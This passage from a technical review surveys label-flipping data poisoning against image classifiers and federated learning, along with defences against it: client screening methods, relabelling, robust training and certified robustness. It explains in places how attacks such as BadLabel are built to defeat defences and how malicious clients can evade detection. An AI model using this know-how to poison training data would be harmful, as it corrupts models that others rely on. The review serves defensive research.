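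A server with a verified test set could notice such a drop, but the researchers didn't build a detector. With 20% of labels reversed, the client's accuracy fell by only 0.14 points. The 84.33% accuracy is puzzling because randomly reversing 60% of the labels in a two-class task makes most of them wrong, and a model trained on them should be wrong most of the time. The results come from a single run, so the exact figures need checking.

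### Behaviour over several rounds

A federated model can recover from false labels if the attack stops early. When Tolpegin and colleagues limited malicious clients to the first 75 of 200 rounds, the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack. Attackers did more damage late in training. When at least one attacker took part in the final round, the share of attacked-class images that the model recognised was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, than when every client in that round was honest. Excluding a malicious client late can therefore still help, but an attacker loses little by behaving well at first.

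*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds of training are free of attacks. In each of these rounds, the server groups clients by the similarity of their last-layer updates and records the average and standard deviation of similarity in the larger, denser group. Later, it accepts an update only if the update's similarity lies within a set number of standard deviations of that average.

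GShield was tested on two network traffic datasets and two datasets of small images, with 5% to 25% of 50 clients malicious. On one traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, the model trained with GShield recognised 77% of the attacked class, compared with less than 1% for four other defences. The paper's text and tables attribute this result to different traffic datasets. The text also reports an improvement of about 412% on Fashion-MNIST, but the table shows 92.3% for GShield and 88.8% for the best alternative.

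An attacker who is present during the safe rounds could distort the baseline. Honest clients who join later with different data may fall outside it. Sameera and colleagues judge the method mainly by the model's accuracy on the attacked class and its F1 score, neither of which measures how many honest clients it excluded.

AntiFLipper, Rahman and colleagues' own method, doesn't examine the updates at all. It measures how well the current global model predicts each client's own labels. If most clients are honest, the model should disagree with false labels, so a client that flips many of them will have low accuracy. Each client begins with an equal share of trust, and the shares add up to 1. In every round, the server changes a client's trust by

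0.1 × (client's accuracy − average accuracy)²

It subtracts this amount if the client is below average and adds it otherwise, then rescales all the shares so they add up to 1 again. From the third round, it counts how often each client's trust is below 0.0005 and permanently excludes a client the sixth time this happens. The remaining clients' trust determines their weight in the average.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, AntiFLipper found all of them within 18 rounds and excluded no honest ones. The attackers swapped every label, which makes the signal as strong as possible. If 40 of 100 clients instead relabelled just one of ten equally common classes, and the model was 95% accurate on correct labels, the malicious clients' accuracy would be 85.5% and the average across all clients would be 91.2%. The malicious clients' trust would start at 0.01 and fall by about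 0.0003 per round, reaching the threshold after about 30 rounds. If the relabelled class made up only 1% of each client's data, this would take more than 3,000 rounds.

Honest clients can lose trust much faster. If the model is 95% accurate for 99 clients but only 75% accurate for the hundredth, perhaps because that client's photographs are dark, the client loses all its trust in three rounds, and the method would permanently exclude it soon afterwards. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish such a client from an attacker.

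The accuracy figure also comes from the client. A malicious client that reported a figure close to the average would escape the penalty, so the method relies on protected software to calculate and send it. If the software is secure, the server needs very little computation. On MNIST, combining the updates took 3 milliseconds per round, compared with about 120 for LFighter. Rahman and colleagues estimate that clients do about 11% more computation.

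Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, rely on the training loss that clients report. Their method, FL-LTD, calculates

|this round's loss − last round's loss| / last round's loss

It flags a client if this change is unusually large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. The server then reduces the client's weight for several rounds but lets the weight recover if the client's reports become normal, which harms honest clients less than permanent exclusion.

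FL-LTD's only test used five MNIST clients, one of which misreported its loss. Final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The comparison is hard to interpret because plain averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so misreporting alone couldn't have lowered its accuracy to 41%. More importantly, no client flipped any labels, so the test provides no direct evidence that FL-LTD can detect label flipping. A client that used the same false labels from the first round might have a loss that fell smoothly, and one that controlled its own software could report any loss values.

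### How far the tests reach

Rahman and colleagues ran several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 20 clients, eight of them malicious. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 100 training rounds. In the uneven split, the clients had different mixes of classes.

| Method | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| FoolsGold | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 70.3% | 53.6% |
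| LFighter | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

The four defences were almost equally good when clients had similar data, so testing them on evenly split data does little to show which to choose. The comparison comes from the AntiFLipper paper and favours that method, because it used honest accuracy reports and an attack on every class. LFighter and the method of Tolpegin and colleagues were designed for attacks on a single pair of classes.

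The original tests also differ too much to compare their results directly. In the last column of the next table, a smaller β again means greater differences between clients.

| Method | Data | Malicious clients | How clients' data differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 2–20% of 50 | Even split |
| LFighter | MNIST, CIFAR-10, film reviews | Up to 50% of 20 or 100 | Even split; β = 1; one class per client (MNIST only) |
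| AntiFLipper | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 40% of 20 or 100 | Even split; β = 1 |
| Peer-relative screening | MNIST | 20% of 50 | β = 0.5 and 0.1 |
| GShield | Two sets of network traffic, two of small images | 5–25% of 50 | β = 0.5 |
| BRFID | Network traffic | 1 of 3 | Different mixes of attacks |
| FL-LTD | MNIST | 1 of 5 | Uneven, degree not stated |

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews. It is one of at least four of the nine approaches that were tested on something other than small images. MNIST, the dataset used most often in these tests, is a weak test. Nguyen and colleagues warn that results on it can overstate how well a method works elsewhere, because its images are simple and its classes are balanced and easy to separate.

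All these experiments involve classification, and none tests a federated model that draws masks or boxes. The output-layer signal might carry over to segmentation, where each pixel also has a score for every class, but a small falsified region would contribute little to the total change. Deleted boxes would be harder to detect this way because they don't replace one class with another.

### Choosing a method

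The harm from excluding honest clients depends on how many clients are malicious. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients flip labels, and the server rejects updates at the rates Shrestha and Joshi measured for moderately different data. If every client took part in a round, the server would reject about 19 malicious updates and 95 honest ones. The lost data may also come mostly from a few classes, for example if the server rejected the three specialist hospitals that hold most scans of a rare tumour.

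| What the server has | Clients have similar data | Clients have very different data |
|---|---|---|
| Individual updates only | LFighter. The other clients can usually replace the honest updates it discards. | The plain mean may be safer if clients can falsify only labels. FoolsGold is worth considering if one person may control many accounts. |
| Individual updates and a trusted set that resembles the clients' data | FLTrust or peer-relative screening. | Weighting clients by trust, without rejecting any unless there is other evidence against them. |
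| Individual updates and a trusted set that lacks some classes | LFighter. The trusted set can still test the final model on the classes it contains. | Neither FLTrust nor peer-relative screening, since both may exclude the only clients with the missing classes. |
| Protected software on every client | AntiFLipper, if the attack is likely to affect many labels. | AntiFLipper's score as a reason to investigate, without automatic exclusion. |
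| Only the sum of the updates | A check of the combined model on trusted examples of each class. | The same check, with enough examples of the rare classes. |

The server's operator could also test a method before deployment on simulated clients with class mixes as uneven as those expected in practice. A run without attackers would show how many honest clients the method excludes and which classes lose accuracy. GShield would also need a test with attackers in its safe rounds.

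Bhaskar and colleagues mention FedGT, a method that uses group testing to trace malicious clients despite secure aggregation. In general, group testing means checking overlapping groups and identifying the members that the failed groups have in common. Smaller groups make it easier to find the malicious client but reveal more about each honest one.

Shrestha and Joshi suggest putting doubtful clients on probation instead of applying a single permanent cutoff. During probation, a hospital could have an independent specialist re-label a sample of its scans on site, without sending any to the server. This would check the labels directly, which is impossible from model updates alone, and give an honest client with unusual data a way to return.

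## Repairing the training set and limiting the damage of flips that remain

An audit produces a list of suspect labels, some false and some correct. The owner can delete those examples, relabel them with a program, pay people to relabel them, or keep them and train in a way that gives wrong labels less influence. Some false labels will usually remain, so it also helps to know how much harm they can do.

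### Deleting, relabelling or reviewing

The dog-to-cat audit described earlier had to flag 3,432 images to catch 90% of the flips, 1,350 with flipped labels and 2,082 with correct ones. The table compares what the owner could do with the flagged images. It assumes that a program picks the right class for 80% of them and human reviewers for 95%, and that three workers review each image and are paid 5 cents each.

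| Choice | Images lost | Cost | Correct labels made wrong | Wrong labels left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 3,432 | Almost nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Relabel automatically | 0 | Almost nothing | 416 | 686 |
| Send to people | 0 | $515 | 104 | 172 |
| Keep and train robustly | 0 | Extra computing | 0 | 1,350 |

Deletion is the simplest choice when examples are plentiful, but it discards photographs that were mislabeled but otherwise usable. In this attack, 1,416 of the 5,000 dog photographs had false labels, so deleting all the flips would leave the model with 28% fewer dogs. The loss is more serious in a rare class, where correct labels often look suspicious because few similar examples support them.

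Automatic relabelling reduces errors only if the program is right more often than the labels it replaces. On this list, 61% of the labels were correct, so a program that is 80% accurate helps. Across the whole dataset, 97% of the labels were correct, and the same program would introduce far more errors than it fixed.

Human review is usually best for a short list of photographs, but it becomes expensive when each label needs a specialist, as with medical scans. If the labels are masks, the owner can mark a doubtful region as "unlabelled" and keep the rest of the image. Boxes usually don't allow this, so someone has to annotate a doubtful image again or remove it.

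### Relabelling by neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an early method for automatic relabelling. For each training example, the method finds the *k* most similar training examples and counts their labels. If the share with the most common label reaches a threshold η, the example gets that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The dataset's owner can repeat the process until no label changes.

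Paudice and colleagues expected attackers to flip clear cases far from the decision boundary, where nearly all the neighbours would contradict the false label. They tested the method on tumour records, spam and handwritten 1s and 7s, training a linear classifier on 100 examples for each. Their attack flipped one label at a time, always choosing the one that did the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the classifier's error was multiplied by 2.8 on the tumour data, 4.5 on the spam and 6.0 on the digits.

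After relabelling, the error on the tumour and spam data was about the same as without an attack, and only slightly higher on the digits. When no labels had been flipped, the method made the classifier slightly worse. The experiments used η = 0.5, so with two classes the neighbours' majority label always replaced the existing one. Paudice and colleagues also used 100 verified examples to choose *k*, so the method did depend on a trusted set.

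They argue that accidental changes to correct labels do little harm because they should affect both classes about equally. That is reasonable for their datasets, where the classes were similar in size, but not when one class is rare. Suppose vans outnumber ambulances by four to one in a part of the feature space where the two look alike, and each image takes the majority label of 11 neighbours. If those neighbours are a random mix, about 99% of the ambulances there will be relabelled as vans, but only about 1% of the vans as ambulances.

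A higher threshold, η, protects some of the ambulances but leaves more of the flips uncorrected. Paudice and colleagues found that the defence became less effective as η rose.

Neighbour-based relabelling can increase the number of wrong labels. In the truck example at the start, 60% of the trucks were labelled "car". If a truck's 11 nearest neighbours are all trucks and the flips fall at random among them, a majority will be labelled "car" about 75% of the time. One pass would therefore raise the share of trucks labelled "car" from 60% to about 75%, and further passes would probably raise it again.

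### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they needed only 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. This is too few to train a detector, so they first trained a network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. They then froze it and scored each remaining training image by

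Σ exp(τ × similarity to example *j*) × *g_j* / Σ exp(τ × similarity to example *j*)

where the sums run over the verified examples, and *g_j* is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. With τ at 13, its score is 0.95 and SAGE deletes it. With τ at 3.5, its score is 0.29 and SAGE keeps it. The paper's tables report both values of τ for what seem to be the same settings.

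Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on clean-label attacks, which alter images but leave their labels correct. Three of these attacks, including feature collision, aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image. SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. For one attack, a competing method called EPIC also reduced the success rate to 5%, but it deleted about 20,000 images.

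The results were weaker on four clean-label backdoors, where attack success fell from 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images but still lowered the success of the one attack tested from 30% to 10%.

The figure of 22 understates the work, because someone has to find the two poisoned examples first. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, an expert searching at random would have to check about 200 on average to find two, even if they recognised every poisoned image they saw. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. The clean examples also need to cover every class. When they were chosen at random, without regard to class, SAGE deleted roughly ten times as many good images.

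The method would probably need to change to handle flipped labels, because it scores each image without using its label. If the two poisoned examples are dogs labelled "cat", a correctly labelled dog resembles them as closely as it resembles the two verified clean dogs, so it would score about 0.5, the threshold for deletion. Comparing each image only with verified examples that share its current label might solve this. Among images labelled "cat", the flipped dogs should resemble the confirmed flips, and the real cats should resemble the verified cats. Han and colleagues did not test this.

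### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some training methods try to limit the effect of wrong labels without removing them. One type assumes that examples with a low loss have correct labels, at least early in training. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. DivideMix sorts the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, then discards the labels of the high-loss group and trains on its images using labels that the network predicts.

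Other methods correct the loss. Suppose the owner estimates that 20% of trucks carry the label "car". When the network gives a photograph a 100% probability of showing a truck, the method converts this prediction into 80% "truck" and 20% "car" before comparing it with the label. A 20% rate of "car" labels among photographs of trucks then matches the converted prediction, so these labels no longer train the network to lower its probability of "truck". Like confident learning, this method assumes that every truck is equally likely to have a false label.

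In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) designed flips that defeat both assumptions. They train a network on correct labels and keep a running score for each image and class, which falls fastest for the classes to which the network gives the lowest probability. They then relabel the images with the lowest scores, giving each its least probable class.

A network trained on the flipped labels learns them easily, even though one trained on correct labels would consider them very unlikely. The flipped images tend to be clear cases, and similar images get the same false label, which creates a simple pattern. After five rounds of training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, the false labels tended to have a lower loss than the correct ones. A method that treats low-loss examples as correctly labeled would therefore favor the attacker's labels at this stage. Later in training, the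 losses of the two groups became nearly indistinguishable.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training.

| Method | 20% random flips | 20% BadLabel flips | 40% random flips | 40% BadLabel flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6% | 75.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
| Co-teaching | 89.0% | 79.5% | 84.7% | 55.5% |
| DivideMix | 96.0% | 82.1% | 94.7% | 57.7% |
| ProMix | 97.3% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 44.1% |
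| Robust DivideMix | 95.3% | 91.8% | 94.7% | 86.0% |

With 40% of labels flipped, DivideMix was 30 points better than ordinary training against random flips but only two points better against BadLabel. ProMix, another method that selects examples that appear clean, was worse than ordinary training.

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own repair. Early in training, it shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises the loss. False labels are more sensitive to this shift, so their losses rise above those of the correct labels and the method can separate the two. But the repair did worse than the original DivideMix when 40% of the labels were flipped between fixed pairs of classes, reaching 84.0% compared with 93.5%. Zhang and colleagues also didn't design flips to defeat the repair.

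BadLabel tests how much a training method can withstand. It isn't a stealthy attack, because at a poisoning rate of 20%, checking 14 random labels gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. The experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show how well these methods work against a backdoor that needs only 3% of the labels.

Adversarial training includes an attacker in the training process. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* applies this in a method called FLORAL, which trains the model on deliberately poisoned labels so that it learns to withstand them. Unlike the noise-tolerant SVM from Biggio's team, FLORAL doesn't require flips to be independent and random, but it covers only attacks without a trigger and offers no guarantee. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch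 and colleagues (2026) warn that defences of this kind often rely on heuristics, and that attackers have defeated such defences by adapting to them.

### Guarantees from noisy labels

A certificate shows that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed any *r* or fewer training labels. The prediction may still be wrong.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such certificates by adding noise to the labels. Imagine training a very large number of two-class models, each on a copy of the dataset in which every label has been flipped with probability *q*, and taking a majority vote. A few more flips by an attacker make little difference amid so much noise. If the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes, the prediction is safe against

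*r* ≤ log(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

flips. With *q* at 0.3, a share of 99% certifies 4 flips and a share of 99.99% certifies 11. A more elaborate calculation roughly doubles these numbers. More noise certifies more flips for the same share, but it also makes the models worse and their votes less decisive.

Training enough models to measure such extreme shares would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear model fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them calculate a safe lower limit on *p* without training any of the noisy copies. The model can use features from a neural network trained without the suspect labels.

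On a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs, for over 99% of test images, an attacker could change an undefended model's prediction by flipping at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each image. The smoothed model was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed model was correct and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels, on half of the test images.

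### Guarantees from separate votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified robustness to more flips with a simpler method. It divides the labels into groups without using their values and trains a separate classifier on each group. Every classifier can also learn from all the images, since a label-only attacker hasn't changed them. The classifiers then vote, and because each label belongs to only one group, a flip can change at most one vote.

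Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers, and 600 vote "truck", 380 vote "car" and 20 vote for other classes. A flip can at best move one vote from "truck" to "car", which narrows the gap by two. After 110 such flips the count is 490 to 490. In general, the number of flips a prediction withstands is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list of classes. If "truck" comes first, the prediction withstands 110 flips; if "car" does, it withstands 109.

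Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 flips on MNIST (1% of the labels), more than 300 on CIFAR-10 (0.6%) and 176 on a set of German traffic signs. The remaining images had weaker certificates or none, and these figures don't show whether they include a rare class. With 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 classifier learns from only 50 labels, and the owner must train 1,000 networks.

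The certificate also applies to images that contain a trigger, because it covers every possible choice of flips. But the published figures are for ordinary test images, and the vote on a truck image with a trigger might be much closer. FLIP's main attack used 1,500 flips, far more than these certificates cover.

To use a certificate, the owner needs an upper limit on how many labels are false. If a reliable checker finds no errors in 1,000 random labels from a dataset of 50,000, the owner can be about 95% confident that fewer than 150 labels in the dataset are false. Predictions certified against 150 or more flips are safe at that level of confidence. If thousands of labels are honest mistakes, a certificate of this size cannot cover them all.

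### Exact certificates

The formula for votes is conservative because it assumes that one flip can always change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) introduced LabelCert, which analyzes the classifier's training to determine whether flips can change a prediction. Very wide neural networks behave almost like support vector machines with a particular kernel, so LabelCert can write their training as a set of equations and use a solver to search for flips that would change the prediction.

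The result is exact for an infinitely wide network, but the search becomes unmanageable as the dataset grows. The original paper puts the limit at graphs of linked documents the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer, two small research datasets. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the limit as two classes and 20 to 40 labels in total. Its own method, which also divides the labels into groups, handles far larger graphs. It performed nearly as well as LabelCert when 5% of the labels were flipped and better at 10%.

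Mohgaonkar and colleagues found conditions under which the exact calculation takes a manageable time, and combined the calculation with voting. Suppose ten classifiers vote 7 to 3, and the winner also wins ties. The cautious formula certifies two flips. Now suppose the exact calculation shows that changing any of the seven winning votes takes at least 40 flips. An attacker must change three votes, which takes at least 120 flips, so the number of certified flips rises from 2 to 119.

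On CIFAR-10, ten such classifiers withstood up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 classifiers with the cautious formula, and they required much less training. But the exact result again applies to infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use a looser method that can stop giving useful limits after a few training steps.

### How few labels can change one prediction

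In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who cares about a single prediction, such as a loan applicant who wants to be approved. They looked for the smallest number of training labels that would have to change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give the attacker's answer. In one case, changing two of 1,404 training labels was enough for such a classifier to classify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

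Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so Gupta and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the target with the attacker's label, trained a classifier and counted how many of the original labels it contradicted. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solved each exactly and added the results.

Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. On census records it was about 3%, or 2,500 of 80,000 labels. The lower limits were often close to zero, so the true minimum could be much smaller. On one set of clothing pictures, for example, the lower limit averaged 0.01 and the upper limit 1,390.

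Training won't necessarily find a suitable classifier, even if one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified and trained new classifiers, the target got the attacker's answer 17% of the time on the digits, 33% on the census records and over 90% on most of the text datasets. Their count can also be too high, because it includes every label that the new classifier contradicts, even those that an ordinary classifier would contradict without an attack. For the same reason, the lower limit doesn't guarantee that an attacker needs that many flips.

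The two-flip example still shows why accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of attack. One changed prediction in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the attacker's target probably isn't in the test set. Gupta and colleagues suggest a more useful check for disputed decisions. A person refused a loan could ask which few training labels the refusal depended on and have someone verify them.

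### When to stop repairing

The owner should start by deleting or relabelling the examples whose labels are most likely to be false, because this loses the fewest good examples. After each round, they should retrain the model from scratch, so that the removed labels no longer affect it, and test every class separately on a trusted set.

Suppose the first round raises accuracy on dogs from 80% to 88%, and the second raises it to 90%. The third leaves accuracy on dogs at 90% but lowers accuracy on ambulances from 85% to 74%. The owner should go back to the dataset from the second round, since the third evidently removed ambulances with correct labels.

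Small changes in accuracy can be due to chance. With 100 verified images in a class and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. With 400 images it is 1.5 points. The owner should also set aside some verified images for a final test, because if the same images are used both to choose the best of many versions and to test it, its accuracy will look higher than it is.

A backdoor needs a different stopping rule because it doesn't show up in these accuracy figures and because, as Dey and Islam found, removing more flips eventually stops helping. If the records trace the known flips to one vendor or account, the owner can discard all of that source's labels and have someone else label the images, which also removes the flips the audit missed.
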